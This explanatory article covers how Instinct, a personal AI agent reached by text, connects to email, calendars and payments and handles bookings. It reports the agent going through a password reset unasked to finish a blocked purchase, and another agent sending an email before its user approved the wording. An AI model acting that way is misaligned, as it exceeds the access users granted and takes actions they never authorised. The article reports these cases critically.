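# How Instinct's text-message agent handles email, calendars and bookings

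## What Instinct is and how a text-message agent works

Instinct is a personal AI assistant that people reach by text message, phone call or email. It has no app. A user can text that they need to be in New York tonight, and Instinct will book the flight, the hotel and the car. It uses the user's accounts as well as its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer, according to *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco company that does business as Instinct, makes the product. Its founder, Noah Shinn, gave his first long public account of the product on the podcast *Invest Like The Best* on 28 September 2026. Chinese outlets published detailed translations and summaries of the interview, which do not always agree on what Shinn said.

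Shinn is 23, left Northeastern University in 2023 and worked at the AI company Sierra before starting Instinct. Accounts of the founding date differ. Shinn puts the start about a year before the interview, and 投中网's *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026) dates the private beta to February 2026. But the software vendor Vellum, citing a Forbes report on California filings, says Shinn registered the company only in April, so the team was presumably at work before then. In August the company raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. By September it was in talks to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Information's *AI Agent Startup Instinct in Talks for $10 Billion Valuation*, and it announced that round on 28 September. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, lists Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Coatue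 as investors. The company had 14 employees at the time. A week before the announcement, Colliander (2026) noted in *Inget pris, inga intäkter* that the service was free and open only to invited users. On 14 October 虎嗅网 reported that newcomers still needed an invitation code.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot only replies with text, while an agent also tries to carry out the task. For example, an agent asked to cancel a subscription will try to cancel it instead of just explaining how.

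Both rest on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The technical difference lies in the software around the model, which in an agent treats some of that text as commands, carries them out with tools (search this mailbox, open this page, send this message) and feeds the results back to the model as new text. Latent Space's *How Anthropic ships the #1 LLM in the World safely*, an interview about the platform on which Anthropic's customers build agents, calls the model the "brain" and the parts that act the "hands". The model only outputs a request to click on a website, and another program does the clicking. A developer can put a check between the request and the click.

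A user might text Instinct, "Cancel the streaming service I don't use." Shinn described a similar case in the interview, and 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), a Chinese translation, includes the details of the login and the confirmation code. Instinct has not published how its agent loop works, so the other steps described here are based on how such agents generally work.

1. The message arrives, the software matches the sender's number to a user, and it starts the model.
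2. The software gathers context. The request doesn't name the service, so the model needs the user's recurring charges, if the user has connected a bank account, and anything relevant in memory, which is the agent's store of past conversations and facts. All of this goes into the model's input, because the model has no other access to the user's affairs.
3. The model produces the next action, and only the next one. If two services look unused, the sensible action is a text asking which to cancel. In 投中网's version of the case, the agent gets the user's agreement before it logs in anywhere.
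4. A tool carries out the action. Here, the cloud computer opens the service's website and logs in.
5. The result comes back and the model checks it. The website wants a code that it has just emailed to the user. So the loop returns to step 3 with a new action: find the code in the mailbox, enter it, press the cancel button, read the page that comes up. A page with an end date for the plan means success. A page with an offer of three months at half price does not, though the two can look alike.
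6. The agent replies. Shinn's example is a brief text reporting that the subscriptions are gone and that the user has saved $2,000 this month. That figure is an illustration; Shinn did not present it as an average.

Steps 3 to 5 may run once or a great many times. Shinn's best-known story concerns a couple who appeared on the big screen at the US Open tennis tournament and wanted the clip. They sent Instinct their seat numbers. Over about 18 hours it emailed the organisers, looked for recordings of the broadcast, questioned customer service and finally reached the staff who edit the video, who supplied the file. No programmer had written a procedure for that. What carried it through was the same loop, with each failed attempt becoming input for the next choice. (It is also a story the founder picked, and it tells us nothing about how often such searches fail.)

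### The parts of Instinct

Users can reach the agent by iMessage, SMS, WhatsApp, phone call or email. Shinn argues against having an app because an app limits people to the functions its designers thought of, while an assistant should take any request. Without an app, Instinct depends on other companies. Apple controls iMessage, and Meta controls WhatsApp and sells a competing agent, Muse. 投中网 points out that a rule change by either company could hurt Instinct, although more than half of its traffic already travels outside iMessage.

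Outlets disagree on how much people use voice with Instinct. 虎嗅网 reports that more than nine in ten users deal with it mainly by voice, while 投中网 reports only that some users conduct more than 90% of their interactions that way. 投中网's much weaker claim is the safer reading, partly because the company puts so much work into its text messages. Shinn assumes that people read perhaps 80% of a message's first line, 50% of its second, and less of each line after that. Replies therefore put the main point first, and the team tests their length and emoji. For matters that don't fit in a text, such as a wedding or a long trip, the agent builds a temporary web page where the user can review and change the details.

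Connected accounts supply most of what the agent can read. Product Hunt's *Instinct* page lists email, messaging, calendar, screen, audio and location. Agents of this kind usually connect through an access token, a revocable key, so the user doesn't have to share a password. The agent's memory stores details it has learned, such as a preferred seat or a meal requirement for flights. It can start storing them before the first request. The technology newsletter Sources noted in August that the agent researches a new user's background during setup.

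Instinct uses its own computer when no connection exists. The company describes an agent that can "use devices the same way humans do", and Dotson infers from this that it relies on computer use, meaning it loads a page or an app, views it, clicks and types. Shinn's broad claim that the agent can in principle do nearly anything a person can do on the internet depends on this ability, since most small businesses have a website but no special interface for software. Computer use in general is fragile, because a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can break a task that worked the day before.

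*Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent phones businesses. It can also phone its user, and Shinn gives the example of a contract that needs a signature by three o'clock when it is already five to three. A newer feature lets the agents of two people who trust each other exchange free times and files directly, with wider permissions for a spouse than for a colleague.

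### Background tasks and their cost

In the contract example, nobody had asked about the contract, so the agent had to be running already, reading the inbox and comparing it with the current time. A chatbot can't do this. Work that starts without a new message from the user is called a background task. On Instinct, background tasks include checking email, reviewing the calendar, tracking orders and continuing unfinished jobs.

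Shinn describes an agent that "wakes" and "sleeps" throughout the day. According to 龙's account of the interview in *用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元*, it might wake at six because the user gets up at seven, and scan everything so that the morning is in order. These words are metaphors, since a language model does nothing between runs. In agents generally, a "waking" is a run triggered by a timer or an event, such as a new email. Instinct has not explained which triggers it uses or how often they fire.

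Each time the agent wakes, it uses computing power, and the user sees little of this work. Shinn expects more than 90% of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and the usual unit of cost) to go eventually on background work, and expects agents like this to need a hundred to a thousand times as much computing as AI that only answers. A 90% background share would make the total only ten times the live part. Reaching a hundredfold would require either a background share nearer 99% or live replies that use far more computing than a chatbot's. Both are possible, but these are a founder's forecasts, and Instinct has published no usage data to support them.

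The company runs the two kinds of work separately. A person waiting for a reply notices a delay of seconds, so live requests need computing capacity on standby. Jobs such as sorting an inbox can wait an hour or more without the user noticing, so the company can collect them and run them in batches, which keeps its processors busy instead of holding them in reserve. 龙 reports a gain of three to eight times from the same computing power, though 投中网 says gains of this size apply to some tasks, not all.

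Suppose background work makes up 90% of the cost and all of it gets the gain. A threefold improvement would then reduce the whole bill to 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4 of the original, and an eightfold one to about 0.21. The bill would therefore fall by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7, or less if some background tasks don't benefit. That is still large enough to affect whether a free service is affordable.

To cut costs further, Instinct sends hard planning to the strongest models and simple work, such as pulling a date out of an email, to cheaper ones. It also uses distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one to do a narrower job at lower cost.

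None of this has closed the gap, which The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported in September. Instinct began with about 200 friends and relatives of the team and gave each user five invitations. By the time of the interview, it had just over 100,000 users and was growing by 10% to 11% a day. At 10% a day, demand doubles in a little over seven days, while new computing capacity takes months to arrive. Buying ten times what the company needs today would cover about 24 days of growth. Buying late can cost three or four times as much, and buying too early leaves expensive machines idle if growth slows. Growth must slow eventually, because at this rate the number of users would reach the world's population in about four months. Nobody knows when it will slow, and the problem takes up around 40% of founder Shinn's time.

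Instinct was still invitation-only, and invitation codes were selling on eBay for about $300. Its founder, Shinn, considered charging $100 a month, which would have shortened the queue. Shinn decided against it, hoping to reach a billion users with a free service that earns commission from merchants.

### Undisclosed models and error rates

Instinct has not named the models it runs on. 投中网 notes that Instinct has no foundation model of its own, meaning a large general-purpose model trained from scratch. Sources judged from the outside that it "seems to be orchestrating off-the-shelf models" with some extra training for its particular tasks. Shinn has since explained that Instinct sends different tasks to different models, which fits that judgment but doesn't show whose models process a user's mail.

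The claim about quality is just as hard to verify. 龙 reports that Instinct performs close to frontier models, the most capable ones available, at very low cost, with Anthropic's Opus 5 as the comparison. 投中网 makes the narrower claim that some of the cheaper set-ups came near frontier models on measures of user experience in the company's internal tests. Such measures might capture whether people found a reply quick, clear and pleasant, but an agent could score well on them and still cancel the wrong subscription. The company has published neither the tests nor the scores, so the comparison with Opus 5 is weak evidence.

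Instinct also has not released the share of tasks it completes or the share of bookings that come out wrong. Shinn gave figures for growth, spending and how many users stay, but people may well stay with a service that makes occasional mistakes.

The missing figure matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because errors accumulate over the loop. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing catches the failures, a 50-step task finishes without an error only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 95%. A good check in step 5 can catch an error that would otherwise make the task fail, but only the company can measure how well Instinct's check works across all its users.

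## Connecting accounts and what the agent remembers

People join Instinct through its waitlist or a link from an existing user, such as the one Neely posted on LinkedIn on 18 September (*Instinct invite*, 2026). New users give some contact details and choose where to talk to the agent. Bhatia describes choosing WhatsApp and handling email from there (*I've been using an AI agent for a month*, 2026), while Neely uses iMessage, WhatsApp and email. Zeeb writes in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* that everything goes into one continuous thread. That article is on the blog of Vellum, which sells a rival assistant. Several early users wanted separate threads for separate jobs.

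Users usually connect a Google account next. Peter Yang, who writes the newsletter Creator Economy, did this with one tap on a link that the agent had texted. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last revised on 26 August, lists seven services that are connected together: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks. A user who connects Google for the calendar therefore also gives access to their email. Google requires developers to request only the permissions they need, but that rule does little to limit an assistant meant to take any request, since almost any file could matter to some task.

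Users can choose whether to give Instinct their precise location, audio, card details or passwords for other sites. Refusing may disable the features that depend on them. Neely shared a location and now gets warnings about the commute, though this also required a data service from the local transport agency.

### How delegated access works

Instinct receives Google data through Google's official programming interfaces, so the connection almost certainly uses OAuth, the standard procedure for issuing access tokens. The steps are much the same for every program that uses OAuth.

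1. The link opens a page that Google runs, and the user logs in there. The outside company never sees the password, as the email vendor BrandJet points out about its own Gmail connection.
2. Google shows a consent screen with the program's name and the scopes it wants, meaning the actions it could perform. The user reviews them and clicks "Allow".
3. Google issues an access token, and the program attaches it to every request. Google refuses any request outside the scope, whatever the language model has decided to do.
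4. The access token expires, typically after about an hour. To avoid asking the user again, the program keeps a second, longer-lived key called a refresh token and exchanges it for new access tokens. Vonzio, a small vendor of agents, stores this key in encrypted form and obtains access tokens on demand. Renewal is what allows an agent to check an inbox at six in the morning while its owner is asleep.
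5. The user revokes access. With Instinct, this can mean telling the agent to disconnect or using the settings page. The user can also do it in the Google account itself, which works even if Instinct's software doesn't. Either way the agent can no longer read or send, but it keeps what it has already copied until the user has that deleted.

Google's own list of connected programs is worth a look before adding another. Yang found more than 80 on it.

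### Reading, drafting and sending in Gmail

Gmail divides access into several permissions. Workato's *Gmail MCP server*, which documents an unrelated product, reproduces most of the wording users see on the consent screen.

| Permission | Read mail | Save drafts | Send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| View your email messages and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Send email on your behalf | No | No | Yes |
| Manage drafts and send emails | Drafts only | Yes | Yes |
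| Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google has no permission for drafts alone, so a program allowed to save a draft is also allowed to send it. An agent only drafts if its developer withheld the sending tool or, much less securely, if someone told the model not to send. Anthropic's *Gmail* page for its assistant Claude lists separate tools for creating a draft, replying, forwarding and sending, and the software around a model can offer it one without the others. Read-only access is easier to enforce. The AI company Intric offers a Gmail connection that can't send, reply, forward, label, archive or delete.

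Instinct's policy lists the Google services but not the Gmail permissions. The permissions very probably include sending email, because Bhatia answers email through the agent without opening Gmail. A new user can check by reading the consent screen before clicking "Allow", and an existing user can check Instinct's entry in Google's list of connected programs.

### Passwords and screens

Some tasks can't be done with a token. Yang's agent searched the mailbox for ways to save money and suggested cancelling a Google AI subscription, which would save more than $1,000 a year. The Google connection apparently didn't let the agent cancel it, because the agent asked for a two-factor code, the one-time number that confirms a login. When that failed, it asked Yang to put the Google password in its Vault, a store for sensitive material. It then cancelled the subscription.

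The job got done, but a password gives much more access than a token because it isn't limited to specific permissions. Whoever logs in with it can read the mail, change the recovery phone number and spend money. Disconnecting Google from Instinct doesn't cancel the password. The user has to change it and sign out the other devices, because Instinct's cloud computer may still be logged in.

Screen access is even broader than access to Gmail, because a screen capture shows whatever is open, including a bank statement or a colleague's private message. In August, Zeeb reported that Instinct's terms of service described receiving screen captures, cursor movements and keyboard input from the user's device. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, also mentions screen recordings and keyboard input.

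A text message can't carry any of that, so collecting it would take software on the device. Instinct's August policy covers "related Mac OS and mobile applications", but it is unclear whether the company ever released the Mac app. In the 28 September interview, Shinn still described Instinct as having no app, and neither Neely nor Bhatia mentions installing one. The policy also lists keystrokes and cursor positions among the data that Instinct collects automatically, but it describes these as records of how people use Instinct's own services, which could mean no more than typing on its website.

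A person who only texts the agent has no reason to think it can see their screen. macOS asks for separate permission before a program can record the screen, monitor the keyboard or use the microphone, so anyone offered a Mac app can check which of these it requests.

### How the agent remembers

A language model retains nothing about a user from one run to the next, so the software around it supplies the memory. In most agents, that software stores text, later searches it for pieces that seem relevant, and adds them to the model's input along with the new request.

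Suppose a user texts in March that her brother can't eat nuts, and the software saves a note. In June she asks for a table for four, including Tom. If the search connects Tom with the brother, the software adds the note to the model's input and the model can act on it. Otherwise, the model books the restaurant as though she had never mentioned the allergy, even though the note is still in storage. The software can't avoid this by inserting everything it has stored, because the input has a maximum length and every token costs money.

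Instinct hasn't published the design of its memory. What it holds falls into three groups, which go wrong in different ways.

Conversation history records what the user and the agent wrote to each other. It is an accurate record, but people change their minds, so an instruction from spring may contradict one from autumn. The software or the model then has to determine which still applies.

Inferred preferences are conclusions the user never stated. Four aisle-seat bookings might produce the note "prefers the aisle", even if an employer's travel desk chose all four. Instinct uses past interactions to personalise its suggestions, and Neely praises its recall and says some suggestions "genuinely caught me off guard". A wrong inference is harder to correct than a wrong statement because the user may not know it exists. Asking the agent what it has stored helps somewhat, but the answer can include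 only what its search finds.

Instinct keeps copied account data, which is text taken from a mailbox, calendar or document. Zeeb reports that an early user, Claire Vo, found the full text of messages in an export of her Instinct data. An agent could instead look up each email in Gmail when a task needs it and keep nothing. Copies make searching faster and background tasks simpler, but they go out of date and remain after the user disconnects the account. Anthropic also keeps what Claude retrieves from Google accounts on its own servers, but says that Claude reads those accounts only when the user asks for something that requires it. An agent that sends a digest every morning, as Bhatia's does, has to read mail without a new request each time.

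Shinn worked on agent memory before founding the company. The 2023 paper *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues, describes an agent that attempts a task, receives feedback on the result and writes a short note on what went wrong. The note is included in the input for the next attempt, so the agent can improve without retraining the model. There is no evidence that Instinct uses this method to learn from failed bookings.

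### How much users share

Shinn treats a user first sharing a credit card as a sign of trust. In the September interview, as 龙 reports it, Shinn said 40% of users had done so within three weeks. The total includes users who had already left, so the share among those who stayed is probably higher.

But the figure describes a small and unusual group. At about 10% growth a day, Instinct's user base would multiply by about 7.4 in three weeks (1.1²¹). If that rate held throughout, only about one user in seven had joined early enough to be counted. These early users were also the closest to the friends and relatives the company started with, and had more reason than most to trust it.

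Shinn's other figure is a retention rate of 80% among users who had shared at least one sensitive piece of information and come to trust the agent. Sharing may make people stay, perhaps because an agent with a card can do more for them, but the figure doesn't show this. People who like a service are more likely both to trust it with a card and to keep using it. Also, people who give up on the second day never reach the point of sharing, so the figure leaves them out.

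Timing alone can create a large retention gap between users who share a card and those who don't. Suppose that 50 of 100 new users leave before anyone has shared anything. Of the other 50, 40 share a card and 10 don't, and 80% of each group stay, leaving 32 sharers and 8 non-sharers. Retention is then 80% among the 40 people who shared and 13% among the 60 who didn't, even though sharing had no effect on anyone's decision to stay.

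Shinn didn't give a retention rate for users who had shared nothing, or say what period the 80% figure covered. Keeping 80% of users for a week would be much less impressive than keeping them for six months. Instinct could test whether sharing affects retention by randomly varying how early the agent first asks for a card, then comparing how many people in each group still use the agent some months later.

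### What to connect first

The most consequential choice is whether to connect a main mailbox or a secondary one. The main mailbox usually receives the password-reset links for a person's other accounts, so an agent with access to it can get into nearly all of them. Zeeb relays a report from the investor Anish Acharya that when a site stopped Instinct in the middle of a purchase, the agent went through the password reset without being asked and completed the purchase. According to Zeeb, even enthusiastic testers recommend using a low-risk account.

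A new mailbox, however, starts out empty. Bhatia's morning digest covers an insurance renewal, bills and a shipment, and the agent can report these only because it reads the mailbox where they arrive. As a compromise, Gmail can automatically forward mail from airlines, shops and delivery firms to the secondary address, and Google Calendar can share the main calendar with it, showing only busy and free times if the user prefers. The agent won't see any mail that the forwarding rules miss. Messages in a work mailbox may be confidential, and whether to connect it may be the employer's decision.

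Sending rights are useful to anyone who wants replies to come from their own address in the original thread. They also expose the agent's mistakes to other people. Bhatia's agent once sent a reply to a company's press contact before Bhatia had approved the final wording. Read-only access would have prevented that email, but Instinct has its own email address and could still pass on what it had read. Instinct hasn't said that it offers a read-only Gmail connection, so a user who wants one may have to settle for the secondary mailbox.

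Connecting every account at once suits tasks that need several of them. A trip may need the confirmation emails, the calendar and a card, and an agent that lacks one of them will keep stopping to ask. Connecting one account at a time lets the user see what each adds and how the agent behaves with it. The case for going slowly is stronger than with ordinary software because the agent may start copying data soon after it connects, and disconnecting later doesn't undo that. Even then, connecting Google is a big first step because it covers seven services. Passwords and cards can wait until a task needs them. After several weeks with the agent, Yang trusted it with errands such as booking cinema tickets, "but not much beyond that".

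## Handling email and calendars

An agent with access to a mailbox can report what has arrived and reply to it. Bhatia, who fell behind on important emails while planning a wedding, uses Instinct for both. Neely relies on it for drafting and inbox management, and gets a global news brief from it every morning. Instinct hasn't published how its software gets from an incoming email to a reply, so the steps described here are those of email agents in general. In an invented example, a caterer called Dana writes on Monday night to ask how many guests are coming to a wedding, and she needs the number by Thursday.

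### From arrival to reply

The software first has to detect the email. Gmail can notify a connected program whenever a mailbox changes, or the program can check at intervals. Gmail's notification doesn't contain the email, so the program has to fetch whatever is new. The program also has to renew its request for notifications at least once a week, or they stop. If a renewal fails, or if Dana's email lands in a spam folder that the agent never checks, the agent won't process it. The morning summary will still look normal, because nothing in it shows that an email is missing. Often the only sign is a second email from Dana on Friday, asking whether the first one arrived. Users can catch omissions sooner by comparing the summary with their inbox for the first week or two.

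Next, the model ranks what it found, using the sender, any dates in the text and whatever is stored in memory about the user. Without a record of the user's wedding, it can mistake an email from an unknown caterer for advertising. If four important emails arrive each day and the model recognises 95% of them, it still overlooks one about every five days. A longer summary would include more of them, but people skim long summaries. Hermes, the agent Yang runs at home, picks three things to focus on each morning and adds any follow-ups, according to Creator Economy. A list that short is easy to read, but on a day with five urgent matters it leaves out at least two. A user can suspect bad ranking when a newsletter is listed above an email with a close deadline, or when an email first appears in the summary on the day of its deadline.

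The summary reduces each email to a line or so and can get facts wrong. "Dana needs the number by Thursday" might become "Dana confirmed for Thursday", or the model might confuse her email with the florist's. A wrong date can look plausible, so the user has to open the original email to spot the error, which is worth doing before acting on any date or sum that matters.

The user now texts, "Tell her 80, and ask about vegetarian options." The agent has to work out from the conversation who "her" is. Because all of a user's business with Instinct runs through one thread, "her" could be Dana, the florist or a sister the user mentioned an hour ago. In Gmail, the user would have settled this by pressing the reply button under a particular message. With Instinct, the user can spot a wrong recipient only if the agent shows the address line, so users should ask to see it with every draft.

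The model writes the draft from the instruction, Dana's email and perhaps some stored facts. It also tends to add what such emails usually contain, such as "we'll send the deposit by Friday" in an email to a caterer, even if the user never promised that. Invented commitments are easy to miss because they sound ordinary. The best check is to trace each promise, date and amount in the draft to its source. A draft can also reveal too much, for example by giving Dana the medical reason for a change of date when the user had told only the agent.

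The user may then ask for revisions, such as "Make it 85, and less formal." A model often rewrites the whole email to change one number, and it can lose a correction from an earlier round. The conversation now contains several versions, and the software must send the latest one, only after the user approves it. Bhatia's agent didn't wait for approval. The user can check which version was sent by comparing the last draft with the copy in Gmail's Sent folder.

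For the reply to join Dana's original conversation, the program must attach the earlier message's identifiers. Without them, she may receive what looks like a new email with no history. The agent might also reply to everyone on the original email, leave out an attachment or use the wrong account. These mistakes show in the Sent folder, but only after the email has gone. Gmail's "Undo" button doesn't help with mail from a connected program, because it works by holding back messages sent from Gmail's own apps for up to 30 seconds.

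### The agent's own email address

In September 2026, Instinct gave its agent an email address. The agent can use it to create and manage accounts, contact businesses and handle support requests, according to Chronicle's *Viral AI assistant Instinct now has its own email address*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. 虎嗅网's *又一个00后造富神话* (2026) adds that the agent can set up a separate mailbox by itself and write to other people for the user. Users can also email the agent, which Shinn compares to emailing a human colleague.

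The agent's own mailbox is most clearly useful for creating accounts. Most websites ask a new customer for an email address and send a link or code to it. The agent can enter its own address, open the confirmation email and finish registering without touching the user's inbox. But password resets, receipts and renewal notices for the account will also go to the agent's mailbox, so someone who stops using Instinct might be unable to get back into it. This hardly matters for an insurance quote, but users should replace the agent's address with their own on any account that holds money or tickets.

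Contacting a business may take one email or a long exchange. When Yang wanted a golf lesson and a sushi dinner, the agent emailed the golf instructor. The restaurant took reservations only by phone, so the agent scheduled a reminder to call.

Support requests usually take longer, and much of that time is spent waiting. Bhatia, for example, had Instinct contact airlines about missing points. In a claim for a lost suitcase, the agent might fill in a form, receive a case number and be asked for receipts, then hear nothing for ten days. Many people give up at this point, but an agent can set a timer and write again. It may still get stuck if the airline refuses to discuss a booking with an email address that isn't on it, which is a sensible rule because an impostor would send much the same email. It may also accept a voucher when the user was entitled to cash, and the user might see only a text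 saying the claim is resolved. Users can reduce this risk by telling the agent at the start which offers it may accept.

A user who has also connected Gmail has two possible senders for any email.

| | From the user's Gmail | From the agent's address |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient sees | The user's name and usual address, often in an existing conversation | An unfamiliar address, usually in a new conversation |
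| Who appears to speak | The user, even if the model chose every word | An assistant, if the name or text makes this clear |
| Where replies arrive | The user's inbox | The agent's mailbox |
| What the task exposes | Permission to send as the user and, for replies, to read earlier mail | Whatever the user tells or forwards to the agent |

The user's own address suits emails to friends, colleagues and anyone who might ignore a stranger. It also makes a mistake more serious, because Dana would reasonably treat a promise from that address as the user's own. If the promise came from an assistant's address, she might check before buying food for 80. But the user doesn't automatically see replies sent to the agent's address. A standing instruction to copy the user on every email solves this, though it also brings back some of the inbox clutter the agent was supposed to remove.

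Forwarding messages to the agent's own email address protects privacy only if the user's main mailbox stays unconnected. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains this advantage for Meta's agent, where the user can forward particular messages and keep the rest of the inbox private. If an Instinct user has connected Gmail, also using the agent's address doesn't reduce what the agent can read. Forwarding can also share more than the user intends, because a forwarded email often includes the earlier conversation.

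Nous Research's *Give Your Agent Its Own Email Address*, a guide for Hermes users, recommends creating a new mailbox for the agent and warns against ever giving it access to a personal one. It also suggests separate accounts for the mail an agent manages and the mail people send to chat with it. Instinct's address seems to serve both purposes, since users send requests to it and businesses send replies. The agent therefore has to distinguish its user's instructions from fake ones in strangers' emails.

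### Reading and changing a calendar

A program can read a calendar in full, with titles, places and guests, or retrieve only the busy periods. Google Calendar supports both. Busy periods are enough to find a free half-hour, but the program needs locations to work out that a lunch across town makes a meeting straight afterwards impossible.

Even with a full calendar, the agent may propose a time the user knows is taken. An all-day conference entry may be marked "free", or the user may never have connected their work calendar. If the agent has already sent the proposal to someone else, the user has to withdraw it.

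When the other person doesn't use Instinct, the agent usually has to propose times by email. Suppose it offers five people three different half-hour slots each. If it reserves every slot until they answer, it blocks seven and a half hours of the user's week for two and a half hours of meetings. If it reserves none, two people may accept the same slot. A reasonable compromise is to offer overlapping slots, check the calendar again before confirming, and apologise to whoever answered second if two people choose the same time.

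When Instinct adds an event, Google Calendar can send an invitation to every guest, so a wrong guest or date can reach other people immediately. Instinct also adds events as part of other work. 龙 reports that the agent adds a trip to the calendar after booking it. It helps to have the agent text back the weekday, date, time and time zone, such as "Friday 11 December, 9:00 Pacific", because a mismatch between the weekday and the date reveals a mistake.

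In Shinn's example of the contract due at 3:00, the agent phones the user at 2:55, explains that the document is in the inbox and offers to send another email to bring it to the top. To make this call, an agent has to find the deadline, perhaps inside an attachment, establish that the user hasn't signed yet, and judge that a text might go unread. It can set a timer when it first reads the email and check again just before calling, which avoids checking the inbox every minute, or 1,440 times a day.

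The example also shows how such warnings can fail. If the deadline is 3:00 in New York and the user is in San Francisco, it passes at noon local time, and a call at 2:55 comes almost three hours late. If the user has signed on paper, the agent may find no record of it and call unnecessarily. Even a correctly timed call leaves the user only five minutes to read the contract. A better assistant would have texted in the morning and called only as a last resort. Shinn gave the call as an example of what the agent does, and Instinct hasn't published how many deadlines the agent catches or misses.

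### The Trusted Person Network

Arranging a meeting by email can take several rounds, particularly if someone is travelling. Instinct's Trusted Person Network lets two users' agents arrange it directly with each other. For example, if a user says they want to see someone before the end of the week, their agent contacts the other person's agent, the agents find a time when both people are free, and the meeting goes into the calendar. The agents can also share files.

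Users connect only with people they trust, and choose what each person's agent can access. In 虎嗅网's translation of Shinn's account, partners might share nearly everything, while a colleague might see only free times and emails about a joint project. The podcast's host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, imagined opening access for one day so that a friend's agent could ask for neighbourhood recommendations, but this may not be an existing option.

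Permission to share free times is more reliable than permission to share "emails about the project". Software can remove titles, places and guests from every event before sharing anything from the calendar, but a model has to judge whether each email is about the project. Some emails can't be classified correctly either way, such as one that covers the project in one paragraph and a colleague's illness in the next. For a dependable limit, users can share free times and send project documents individually.

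*Your Agent Should Talk to Mine*, an essay about a protocol called Mahilo that connects different people's agents, gives the example of an agent that should answer "not available Tuesday afternoon" without revealing a 3 p.m. visit to a particular hospital. The safest design is to give the model that talks to other agents only the busy times. A model that knows about the visit is more likely to reveal it, even if told not to, especially if the other agent asks why Tuesday doesn't work. The essay also points out that writing rules about what to share with every friend, colleague and relative by hand would be tedious. Broad presets for partners, friends and colleagues would save most of that work, but they would fit some relationships badly.

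Shinn says that if another person's agent used calendar access to look for other private information, the user's Instinct would raise an alarm and block it. The company hasn't published tests of this protection. The sharing levels limit only what the other person's agent can obtain. Both agents run on Instinct's service, so the company may hold data from both calendars, whatever the two users share with each other.

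Larger groups can use the network too. Shinn describes about six friends whose agents plan a weekly get-together based on their free times, shared interests and recent Spotify listening. The agents once ordered a large Uber, planned a route past everyone's home and told each person when to come downstairs. This required everyone's home address, which is more sensitive than the fairly harmless listening data. Groups like this are probably unusual for now, since Instinct was still invitation-only at the time of the interview and scheduling with anyone who hadn't joined had to go by email or some other route.

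### Example: a call between San Francisco and London

In this invented example, a user in San Francisco and a contact in London want a half-hour call in winter. The user is free from 9:00 to 11:00 and the contact from 16:00 to 18:30, each in local time. London is eight hours ahead, so the contact is free from 8:00 to 10:30 Pacific time. Both are free from 9:00 to 10:30 Pacific, which is 17:00 to 18:30 in London. If calls begin on the hour or half-hour, this one can start at 9:00, 9:30 or 10:00 Pacific.

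Suppose the San Francisco user takes a child to school before 9:00 and sees a cardiologist at 11:00. What the London contact can learn depends on what the user shares.

| What the user shares | What the contact's agent receives | What the contact can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full calendar | School run, 8:00–9:00; cardiologist, 11:00–12:00, with the clinic's address | The user's family routine, a possible heart problem and where the user will be |
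| Busy times only | Busy 8:00–9:00 and 11:00–12:00 | When the user is occupied, but not why |
| One proposed slot | "Can you do 9:00 Pacific?" | That the user can probably talk at 9:00 |

All three methods find a time, so sharing the full calendar has no benefit here. It would help only if the agents had to decide which appointment to move, and even then the user could label an event as movable instead.

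Proposing one slot at a time may take longer. If the San Francisco agent starts with its user's earliest free time, its first proposal works, because 9:00 there is 17:00 in London. If the London agent starts with its user's earliest free time, it first offers 16:00 and 16:30, which are 8:00 and 8:30 in San Francisco, and succeeds on the third attempt. The two extra rounds take agents a few moments, but could take people a day or more by email.

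Each refusal also reveals part of the user's calendar. After those three attempts, the London agent can infer that the San Francisco user is unavailable at 8:00 and 8:30. An agent that could ask about all 80 half-hours in a 40-hour working week could reconstruct the user's busy times without permission to see them. One-slot sharing protects the user only if the software also limits how many times another agent may ask.

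A free slot isn't always convenient, either. A 10:00 call suits someone in San Francisco who dislikes early meetings, but it keeps the London contact at work until 18:30. Agents can't infer such preferences from busy times, so each user would have to tell their agent, and the agents would need some rule for whose evening or morning matters more.

The eight-hour difference between Pacific time and London shrinks to seven for two or three weeks in March and one week in autumn, because the United States starts daylight saving time before Britain and ends it after. The contact's free period is then 9:00 to 11:30 Pacific, and the overlap grows to the user's full two hours. A weekly call at 10:00 Pacific moves from 18:00 to 17:00 in London, where the contact may be in another meeting. An agent that stores the event under a named time zone, such as Los Angeles, will show the change correctly. If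 it stores a fixed eight-hour difference, one of the two people will turn up an hour early or late.

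## Making bookings, purchases and phone calls

In the September interview, Shinn described a user who sends Instinct a voice message saying they need to be in New York tonight, and does nothing else. 龙 and 虎嗅网 both retell the example, but only 虎嗅网 says the agent checks the user's schedule first, and only 龙 mentions the user's location and choice of card. Shinn left out many of the steps, so the last column is an inference from what any agent would have to do.

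| Step | What Shinn described | What the agent must also do (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user records one voice message | Transcribe it and decide whether "tonight" means leaving or arriving |
| Starting point | The agent checks the schedule and finds where the user is | Choose an airport and allow time to reach it |
| Flight | It applies the user's preferred airline, seat and meal | Search current fares and decide which preference to give up if none fits |
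| Payment | It uses the preferred card | Enter the legal name and birth date, pass any login or bank check, save the confirmation number |
| Hotel | It books a room | Choose an area, a price and a number of nights |
| Car | It books an Uber for the airport transfer | Time the pickup to the flight |
| Calendar | It adds the trip | Convert the time zones |

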